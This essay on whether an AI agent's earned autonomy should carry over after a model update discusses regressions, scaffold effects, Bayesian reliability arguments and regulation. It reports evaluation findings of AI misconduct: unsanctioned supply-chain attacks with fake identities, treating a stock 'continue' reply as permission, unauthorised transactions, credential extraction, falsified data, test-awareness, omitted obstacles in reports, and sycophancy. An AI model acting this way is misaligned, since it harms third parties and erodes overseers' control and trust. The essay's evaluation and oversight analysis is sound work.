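All the rules for raising and lowering autonomy assume that the agent handling the next claim is the same one that earned the record. After an update, that may no longer be true. The developer may have changed very little or almost everything, and the shop usually can't tell which.

The effects of a change are easier to trace in ordinary software than in a language model. When a programmer fixes a rounding error in the shop's payment tool, she edits a few lines of code. A colleague can read those lines, find the parts of the program that use them and test those parts again. A language model has no line of code for judging photographs or choosing a refund amount. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and the same weights contribute to many abilities. If the developer trains the model further to write politer letters, the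 training may also change weights that affect how it reads the returns policy. Nobody can tell from comparing the old and new weights which refunds will now go wrong.

An updated model can fail at tasks that the old version handled correctly. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found these regressions to be prevalent in language classifiers after "even the slightest changes" to the training process.

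A developer's release notes can only cover what it meant to change and what it tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports dozens of test results but warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The results can also be wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on medical questions because it had misconfigured the test.

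### Four kinds of update

The most visible kind of update is a switch to a new model, such as from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The new model has a different name, and the organization using it usually knows when the switch happened.

In a silent change, the developer replaces the model but keeps its name. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. So the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not refer to one fixed set of weights. The shop might first notice a silent change when wrong refunds increase, or it might never notice.

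Changing a setting alters how a model runs without changing its weights. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the model's evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort". A shop that chooses a lower effort to save money may get an agent that performs below the published scores.

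The fourth kind of update is a change to the scaffold, which the shop can make itself. It might add a tool, rewrite the prompt or change what the agent remembers between steps. These changes can matter as much as a new model, even when they look routine.

### One model with two scores

On the same day in September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

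ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The lower score came from a standard scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model selects. The higher score came from a scaffold with OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The effort setting also differed, "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one, so the headline figures mix two changes that the full results separate.

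| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the scaffold raised the score by 36 points. The scaffold also affected how much the effort setting mattered. Across effort settings, scores varied by 45 points in the standard scaffold, where low effort did worse than none, but by only about three points with OpenAI's features. Testing the effort setting in one scaffold would therefore have shown little about its effect in the other. In the standard scaffold, the low-effort run also cost more than the maximum-effort run ($38,166 versus $26,098).

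A track record therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together, and comparisons between models easily mislead when they ignore the scaffold. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had run in the standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still scored about 55 points higher than Sol in that scaffold, but the other 37 points in the popular comparison came from a different scaffold and setting.

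As Qu and colleagues found with coding agents, the scaffold affects how an agent behaves as well as how capable it is. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. The rate fell to 7.4% when OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and to 6.8% when it replaced Sol with GPT-6 Astra without adding the policy.

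### How a better model breaks old tasks

Suppose the shop has 1,000 old claims with known answers and runs both versions of its agent on them. The old version gets 80% right and the new one 85%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 100 mistakes but makes 50 new ones, called negative flips, on claims that the old version handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides negative flips by all tasks, which here means 50 out of 1,000 claims, a negative flip rate of 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the tasks that the old model got right, which here means 50 out of 800, or 6.25%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured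 Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which here is one third. The 6.25% rate should matter most to the shop, because it had good reason to trust the agent on those 800 claims.

We can't tell from the two success rates how many flips there were. A gain of 50 correct claims means only that fixes outnumbered new mistakes by 50. There could have been anywhere from 0 to 150 negative flips. At 150, every error by the new version would be on a claim the old version got right. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, we would expect 120 negative flips.

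In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran experiments in which people learned from experience when to accept a system's advice and when to overrule it. An update that made the system more accurate could still make the team perform worse, because the system now made mistakes where people had learned to rely on it. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the shop's update, that share is 93.75%.

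The refund agent could cause the same problem. Suppose the old version's 200 failures were exactly the claims with photographs, and the shop sends all of those to an employee. The agent then pays the other 800 on its own without a mistake. After the update, it can handle half of the photograph claims, but the employee still gets them all, so the shop gains nothing. The agent also gets 50 of the other claims wrong, and nobody checks those. At $60 each, these mistakes cost the shop $3,000, even though the agent is more accurate overall.

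Language model updates have produced many such flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates of more than 60% in some cases, and more flips when the overall improvement was small. On one multiple-choice test, Llama 2 was only 0.17 percentage points more accurate than Llama 1, but the negative flip rate was about 10%. An almost unchanged benchmark score is poor evidence that an update changed little, because it shows only that fixes and new mistakes nearly cancel out, and there can be many of both.

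Some flips between pass and fail have nothing to do with the update. If an agent succeeds at random on 90% of its runs, it will pass a task the first time and fail it the second time in 9% of cases, even if nothing has changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* avoids this by turning off randomness, so that each version always gives the same answer to the same input. That is harder to do for an agent whose tools and customers vary. The shop should also run the old version twice on the same claims and count the flips between those two runs, or it will blame the update for ordinary inconsistency.

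If the shop could predict which claims had regressed, it could check only those. The same paper looked for signs of regression in information available while the models answer, but found no signal that works everywhere.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training by making the new model imitate the old one where the old one was right. This doesn't always work, and a shop that rents a model can't do it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach from the literature, which keeps the old model running and chooses between the two models' answers case by case. If the refund agent only approves or refuses, its two versions would disagree on 150 of the 1,000 claims above. Having an employee settle those would cost $225 and catch all 50 regressions. It would not catch the 100 claims that both versions get wrong.

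### Abilities the old record never tested

An update can also give an agent abilities that its predecessor lacked. A list of regressions doesn't cover these, and the old version's record contains no evidence of how the agent will use them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted attack route. AI agents had to take control of the company's research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

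AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. So the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company. But some limits on an agent work only because the agent can't get around them. If GPT-5.6 Sol had never bypassed the shop's payment controls, the reason might have been restraint or lack of skill, and we couldn't tell which from the record.

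### When conduct changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that its standard tests and a trial with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve the release specifically measured flattery. The model's name stayed the same, and a refund agent built on it could have started giving in to insistent customers with no warning to the shop.

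OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, calling it "our most aligned model" and telling customers they could delegate tasks with greater confidence. On September 28, AISI published an experiment in which Astra behaved worse than its predecessors.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models given difficult hacking exercises would attack someone outside the exercise, for example by slipping malicious code into a public software project that the target used. They gave the models a list of permitted targets and made it look as if earlier attempts had failed and internet access had been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response from the outside world, so nobody was harmed.

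According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed the supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra created fake identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

Astra and Sol can be compared fairly directly, since both faced the same kind of exercise without the safeguards that normally block such attacks. GPT-5.5 attempted fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues had also singled out ten of their 100 scenarios because Astra misbehaved most often in them, but this can't explain the gap. If those ten made up a tenth of the runs and Astra had attacked in every one, its attack rate in the other runs would still be about 21%.

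It is harder to say how often Astra would do this outside a simulation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real, and Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks. The rate also depends on the details of the test. OpenAI had published an earlier AISI count for Astra of 60 out of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI improved the simulation after its early tests, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same behaviour. But they differ by 17 points, which is a reason for caution about the 23-point difference between the two models.

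Wording affected the results here too. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most, it acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, whereas the two older models never did. No person was there to answer, so the scaffold replied to every question with a stock message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this message as permission. The message had not caused this problem with the older models because they never asked. A team whose scaffold answers "please continue" whenever the agent pauses could have the same problem after a model update, even if it changed nothing in the scaffold.

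### Better on most tests

Most of the other results in OpenAI's system card are better for Astra than for Sol. Nearly all come from OpenAI's own tests, but an external evaluator, Apollo Research, also found that Astra falsified data far less often than Sol in a simulated research task.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking outside targets (Souly and colleagues) | 6.3% | 29.2% | Simulated, with safeguards off |
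| Attacking a planted service during a hacking exercise (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% | Only two planted services, with safeguards off |
| Working around a warning or access restriction (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% | Mostly low stakes |
| Unauthorised transactions without a confirmation policy (OpenAI) | 38.0% | 6.8% | Tasks designed to provoke mistakes |
| Falsifying data labels (Apollo Research) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs | Astra often recognised that it was in a test |
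| Severe misconduct in coding work (OpenAI) | 73 flags | 34 flags | One simulated turn for each of 54,218 tasks |

The first two rows are the most puzzling because they rank the two models in opposite order, even though both tests used very hard hacking exercises and checked whether the model would attack something it had no permission to attack. OpenAI created its test after agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not train Astra on planted services of this kind, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Perhaps Astra learned to leave the test's own machinery alone but not other people's systems on the internet, though nobody has tested that explanation. Either way, the shop can't simply ask whether the new version behaves better, because the answer depends on the situation.

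The coding comparison in the last row is the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of coding agents and had both models write the last turn of each conversation, with everything before it unchanged. Another model then checked those turns for misconduct. Flags for severe misconduct fell by 53%, far too much to be chance. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs.

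Even here, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. When a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, for example, Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. The totals also don't show how many of Astra's 34 severe flags were on tasks that Sol had handled properly. All 34 could be negative flips, in which case a company that had let Sol do those tasks unsupervised would see 34 new incidents.

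Apollo Research was more cautious about its result, concluding that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days to test the model, which mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting.

The next updates show that progress from one version to the next may not continue. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to attacks like those in AISI's simulation, but that is the outlet's interpretation. If OpenAI had tightened its tests since September 3, GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved no worse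 than the version already on sale. The case still shows that a small change in version number doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. According to the system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests, and it adjusted when they refuse.

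In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims about its coding work only a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that responded to this improvement by reading fewer logs would have had about eleven weeks before the next version started leaving more out of its reports.

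## Should trust reset with a new version, and how much can carry over?

When the model behind the refund shop's agent changes, the shop's record covers only the old version. The shop can discard that record, apply it in full to the new version, or count part of it and run a shorter trial.

### Three policies

The strictest policy is a full reset. In tianpan.co's *The Autonomy Dial*, a guide for teams that build AI features, any change of model, even to one that does better on benchmarks, sends the affected features back to the lowest of five levels, where the AI only makes suggestions. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a similar rule for banks. Software regularly checks with the model's provider which version is running, and a change can automatically alter the agent's status in the bank's inventory. An agent without validated status can't run. To gain that status,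 the riskiest agents must pass tests with injected instructions and with extreme values in every tool call, and supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring.

The best argument for a reset is that the record describes a version that no longer runs, and nobody can tell from the new model's weights which parts of the record still apply. A reset is also a simple rule, which makes it hard for someone who wants the upgrade to argue for an exception. But a reset discards the record of failures as well as successes. If the old version sometimes skipped the delivery check, the shop should keep those cases and test the new version on them.

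Few publications defend carrying trust over in full, but the practice seems to be common. According to *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang and Hsu, 2026), operators typically load the same persona, memory and rules onto the new model and assume that the agent will behave as before. There are reasonable arguments for this. Some of the agent's past success came from the scaffold, which may not have changed. Newer models also tend to succeed more often than older ones, and reducing trust after every upgrade encourages people to keep a model with known faults.

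Kang and Hsu tested the assumption in 5,760 runs with three open-weight models in 12 regulated fields. They kept everything outside the model the same, and found that some changes of model altered the agent's behaviour considerably while others didn't. Every model's output stated full compliance with the policy, but the models' decisions under pressure differed. The shop therefore has to test what the new version does, because asking it whether it will follow the returns policy wouldn't show whether it will.

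The third policy is partial carry-over. In *Earned, Not Configured*, the blogger shyanming argues that a full reset "burns months of evidence", while full carry-over wrongly treats the record as a measure of the scaffold alone. Shyanming instead proposes suspending the old evidence until the team has rerun past cases on the new model and compared the results. The quicker certificate renewal that Feng and colleagues suggest for minor updates is also partial carry-over.

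How much trust carries over can also depend on the action. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a trading agent gets a new model that has been assessed less thoroughly than the old one. The agent may still analyse securities and recommend trades, but it loses permission to place orders. A trader with a different tolerance for risk might instead let it make practice trades or require approval for real ones. The refund shop could let the new version read orders and draft replies without approval, but require approval for payments until it passes a trial.

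### What a reset costs

The usual objection to a reset is that it takes too long. Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, appeared 60 days apart in 2026. Suppose the shop upgrades at that pace and an employee spends an hour a day checking 20 runs, at a daily cost of $30. The employee can then check at most 1,200 runs of each version, for $1,800, before the next one replaces it. If all 1,200 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.25%.

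The table shows how long a new version with no track record would take to meet the shop's earlier targets if the employee used all her checks on one kind of action.

| Target | Clean runs needed | Days at 20 a day | Share of a 60-day life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle refunds, expected failure rate of 2.5% | 38 | 2 | 3% |
| Kettle refunds, 95% bound of 2.5% | 119 | 6 | 10% |
| Laptop refunds, expected failure rate of 0.17% | 598 | 30 | 50% |
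| Laptop refunds, 95% bound of 0.17% | about 1,800 | 90 | 150% |
| Account deletions, 95% bound of 0.01% | about 30,000 | 1,500 | 2,500% |

For kettles, a full reset costs between $57 and $179 in checks, so the shop may as well do it. For account deletion, a reset loses almost nothing, because no version is in use long enough to qualify to delete accounts on its own. The objection matters most for laptops, where the new version would spend half its time in use on trial under the easier of the two targets and would never finish the trial under the harder one.

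### How much an old record can support

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates what an old system's record can contribute to assessing its replacement. In one example, an operator replaces a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system with another that does the same job in the same plant and is probably better.

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor measures reliability by the probability that a system fails on a random demand. She starts with only two beliefs. She is 99% confident that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the new system the highest expected failure probability.

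Before any tests, the calculation has three steps:

1. There is a 1% chance that the old system is worse than 0.001 and a 10% chance that the new system is worse than the old one. Even if these chances don't overlap, there is still an 89% chance that the new system's failure probability is at most 0.001.
2. The assessor has said nothing to limit the failure probability in the other 11% of cases. The worst possibility is that the new system then fails every time.
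3. The worst-case expected failure probability is therefore 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.111.

One clean test rules out a system that always fails. After n clean tests, the worst case for the 11% is a failure probability z that is low enough to survive the tests fairly often but still high enough to do harm. The expected failure probability becomes

[0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.89 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ]

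and the method chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. For ten tests that is about 0.096, and for 1,000 tests it is 0.002. The next table gives the results for three degrees of confidence that the new system is no worse.

| Clean tests | 90% confident | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
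| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With 90% confidence, the first ten tests reduce the worst case by a factor of more than 20, but no number of tests brings it below 0.001. The assessor said only that the old system's failure probability was at most 0.001 and that the new system was no worse. Both statements would be true if each system had a failure probability of exactly 0.001, and no finite run of clean tests can rule that out.

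To get below this floor, the assessor has to say how likely the old system is to have a failure probability well below 0.001. In one example, she gives a full distribution for the old system's failure probability, averaging about 0.001. With 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, the worst case drops to 0.00026 after 10,000 clean tests. It drops much further if she also believes that the old system may be perfect, but that belief would be hard to justify for an agent built on a language model.

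The same method applies to laptops. Suppose all 1,200 of the old version's checked runs were clean laptop refunds. If the shop uses only the 95% bound, the floor is 0.25%, which is above the 0.17% it needs, so no trial would be long enough. If it instead uses the full distribution (a Beta(1, 1) prior updated with the 1,200 refunds) and is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate reaches 0.17% after about 50 clean refunds, compared with 598 after a reset.

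If the shop is only 50% confident that the new version is no worse, it would need about 560 clean refunds, almost as many as after a reset. A long record therefore does little to reduce that number unless the shop also has good evidence that the update didn't make the agent worse.

### Why the old record is a poor starting point

Littlewood and colleagues prove that letting the new version's results continue the old version's count is optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. In Bayesian terms, the shop would be using its final distribution for the old version as the prior for the new one.

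As a simplified example, suppose the old version is equally likely to be good, with a failure rate of 0.1%, or bad, with a failure rate of 10%. The shop gives the new version the same odds, then sees it process 50 refunds without a failure. A bad version would almost never do this, so the new version's expected failure rate falls to 0.15%.

But the update may have improved a bad version without making it good. If it cut the failure rate from 10% to 2%, the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, but the trial could easily miss a fault that it would have exposed before the update. A version that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 50 refunds right in a row. The expected failure rate after the same 50 refunds is then 0.63%, four times as high.

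The gap grows with more testing. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system's failure probability averages 0.001 and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 clean tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000026. Using the old system's distribution as the prior would give about 0.000009, about a third as much.

### Does this model fit an AI agent?

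Littlewood and colleagues assume that the new system does the same job as the old one, but companies often upgrade an agent to do more. If the new version starts handling claims with photographs, the shop needs a separate trial for them because the old record contains no such claims.

The environment also has to stay the same. A refund agent's environment may change, because fraudsters adapt and the mix of claims varies with the season. Littlewood and colleagues think their results also apply when an unchanged system moves to a new environment believed to be no more demanding. They warn that this belief can be wrong, as it was when engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5. A shop that changes version just before Christmas has to believe both that the new version is no worse and that the Christmas claims are no harder. If it is 90% confident in each, its confidence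 that both are true could be as low as 80%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao showed that a run of passed tests is much weaker evidence when failures come in clusters, so the trial should cover many kinds of claim.

A single failure probability also combines different kinds of failure. GPT-6 Astra made fewer unauthorised transactions than GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests but attacked outside targets more often in another, so whether it was "no worse" depended on the kind of failure. The shop would have to judge wrong refunds, actions outside the agent's scope and false reports separately. If it is 90% confident that the new version is no worse on each, it may be only 70% confident that this is true of all three at once.

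The formulas also apply only to trials without failures. An agent that fails on 1% of claims has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in 50 claims. If it does, the shop would need another method, such as the sequential test it uses to lower autonomy.

The 90% is the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and colleagues call the numbers in their examples arbitrary, and they know of no case where anyone has put a figure on this belief. They suggest starting at 50% for a bug fix, because programmers more often improve a program than make it worse. Extra safety checks around an otherwise unchanged system, or formal analysis of both programs, could justify a higher figure, but retraining a model provides neither. Kang and Hsu's results also suggest that confidence from one model change may not apply to the next, because the drift depended on the particular pair of models. The shop therefore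 needs to compare its own two versions directly.

### Ways to shorten the trial

The quickest way for the shop to compare the two versions is to run the new one on copies of old claims with known answers and check which decisions change. It could replay 1,200 claims in about a day, although collecting them took two months. If the new version makes the same decision on every claim, the shop can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such claims is at most 0.25 percentage points higher than the old version's.

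For agents that respond to equipment faults, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that the operator replay recorded faults at every update and accept the new version only if an independent validator approves its actions. Similar wording isn't enough. The tutorial also advises checking the format of the agent's output, which is more likely to break than its reasoning and easier to test automatically.

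Format problems are more likely when the new model comes from another developer. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a system of research agents, reports that adding a model from a different family required changes to the scaffold, but adding one from the same family did not. It also cites the AstaBench benchmark, where a newer model modestly improved a general-purpose agent but lowered the scores of several specialised agents. The more closely a team has tailored its scaffold to the old model, the less it should rely on the new model's general reputation.

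Replays are limited because the log contains only what happened with the old version. If the new version asks the customer a question that the old one never asked, the log has no reply. The shop can avoid part of this problem by running both versions on live claims, with the old version acting and the new one recording what it would have done. This is called shadow mode in work on self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists it among the trials that can supply evidence before deployment. It also allows assessors to rerun their calculations as evidence accumulates after an update.

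Running the versions side by side also reduces the number of claims the employee has to check. She can find out which version fails less often by checking only the claims on which they disagree, since shared mistakes count equally against both. If each version can only approve or refuse, exactly one is right in every disagreement. Suppose the new version is right in 10 of 15 disagreements. Starting from a uniform prior, the shop can be about 90% confident that the new version is no worse on these claims, and the 15 checks cost $22.50.

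Finding 15 disagreements is the hard part. If each version fails on a different 1% of claims, they disagree on about 2%, so the comparison takes 750 claims, or about a week at the shop's usual volume. If each fails on a different 0.1%, it takes 7,500 claims, or about ten weeks, which is longer than a version lasts. For laptops, the shop would probably have to use unusually hard claims and assume that a version that does no worse on those also does no worse on ordinary ones. The shop would need to check that assumption separately, because updates can break easy tasks too.

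Neither method shows how customers respond to the new version's actions, so the shop needs a limited rollout to find out. When a team raises an agent's autonomy, tianpan.co recommends applying the new level to 5% of traffic and keeping the other 95% at the old level. The same split works for a new version. If the new version wrongly pays 5% of $60 claims, the errors cost the shop about $450 a month when it handles 5% of the 3,000 monthly claims, compared with $9,000 when it handles all of them. But at 5% of traffic, it would take more than three weeks to handle 119 claims.

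All these methods depend on knowing when the version changes and being able to keep the old one for a while. Version pinning means choosing a specific version of a model instead of whichever one the provider currently offers under that name. The tutorial on fault control also recommends logging the exact model identifier with every decision, because providers may change cloud models without notice. The log then shows which version produced each part of the record.

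Providers can also mix versions deliberately. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation research centre CERRE, describes tests in which providers send some users' requests to an updated model. If the shop's account is part of such a test, its record may combine two versions. The paper also describes private previews, in which selected business customers try a model before its release. A preview would let the shop finish the replays before it has to switch. The shop should ask its provider about these tests and previews, and about how much notice it will get before an old version is withdrawn. Pinning also lets the shop skip every second version, which would halve its number of trials but leave it with the old version's faults for longer.

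### How regulators treat changed products

Regulators of medical devices and railways face a similar choice when a manufacturer changes a product they have already approved. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) simplified 510(k) procedure, the maker of a new device must show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law, in a 2012 order that Littlewood and colleagues cite, requires changes to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before. Both rules let a new product benefit from an old one's record. But Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody seemed to have defined such comparisons mathematically, although much depends on how confident the assessor is in them.

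For devices that use AI, the FDA also lets manufacturers agree on changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the manufacturer to describe the modifications it plans, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still need a new submission.

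The EU's AI Act is closer to a full reset. A substantial modification turns a high-risk system into a new one that needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that a change is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the initial assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* of the Act makes an exception for changes that result from a system's continued learning after release, if the provider determined them beforehand and had them assessed.

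In one of CERRE's examples, which is very close to the shop's problem, a vendor of software that screens job applicants replaces the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes the software's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so the vendor can influence the answer by how broadly it defines that assessment. CERRE expects the Commission to issue guidelines.

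Under the EU's general guide to product rules, manufacturers needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This is sensible when an engineer can identify those aspects, but it is much harder to apply to a new language model. A modification can also affect other systems, as in another of CERRE's examples. A vendor updates the software that a hospital uses to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and the update improves its accuracy for elderly patients. Two other systems use those estimates, and they may now receive values outside the range they were tested for. If another agent relies on the refund agent's decisions, the shop has to retest that agent too.

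The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, a month after CERRE's analysis, so providers need to check the amended text before relying on the earlier definitions. CERRE expected the duties for high-risk systems to start in late 2027 or 2028. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement.

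Developers of the most advanced models have a separate voluntary code. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they commit to a full assessment of systemic risks before they put a model on the market, but they needn't repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The code also relaxes some publication duties for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code's assessments cover large-scale risks, so they don't replace a trial on refunds.

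Of these approaches, the FDA's change control plan is the easiest for the shop to copy. Before the next update, the shop could write down which claims it will replay, how many laptop refunds an employee must approve, and which results would make it keep the old version. Otherwise, someone who wants the upgrade may set the pass mark after seeing how the new version did.

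## Do people adjust autonomy to the evidence?

Few people seem to check their agent's logs and retest it after every update, though doing both would give them good grounds for the autonomy they grant. Anthropic's usage study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, has some of the best data on what people do instead. Most of the data comes from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

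At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

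Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience, rather than supervising less. Newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the refund shop, an employee who no longer approves each refund but stops the agent when it opens the wrong order is still supervising it. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which fits this reading. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. At least at Anthropic, people gave the agent more freedom as its results improved, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

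The other explanation is habit. People may turn on automatic approval because the requests are tedious, regardless of how well the agent has performed. That choice could partly explain the rise in interruptions, since someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing the next request, while someone using automatic approval has to interrupt it. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that some may be switching to a setting they prefer.

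The heaviest users may also have been keener on the tool from the start, and so more willing to let it work alone. The data on automatic approval cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took about five sessions a day.

To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know whether people interrupt the turns that are going wrong. Suppose 10 turns in 100 go wrong and a user interrupts nine of the 100. All nine could be turns that were going wrong if she chooses well, but only about one would be if she chooses at random. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases, and Anthropic published no figure that distinguishes them.

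When companies built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks also aren't necessarily dangerous, so less involvement isn't always a mistake.

### Do users start again with each version?

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

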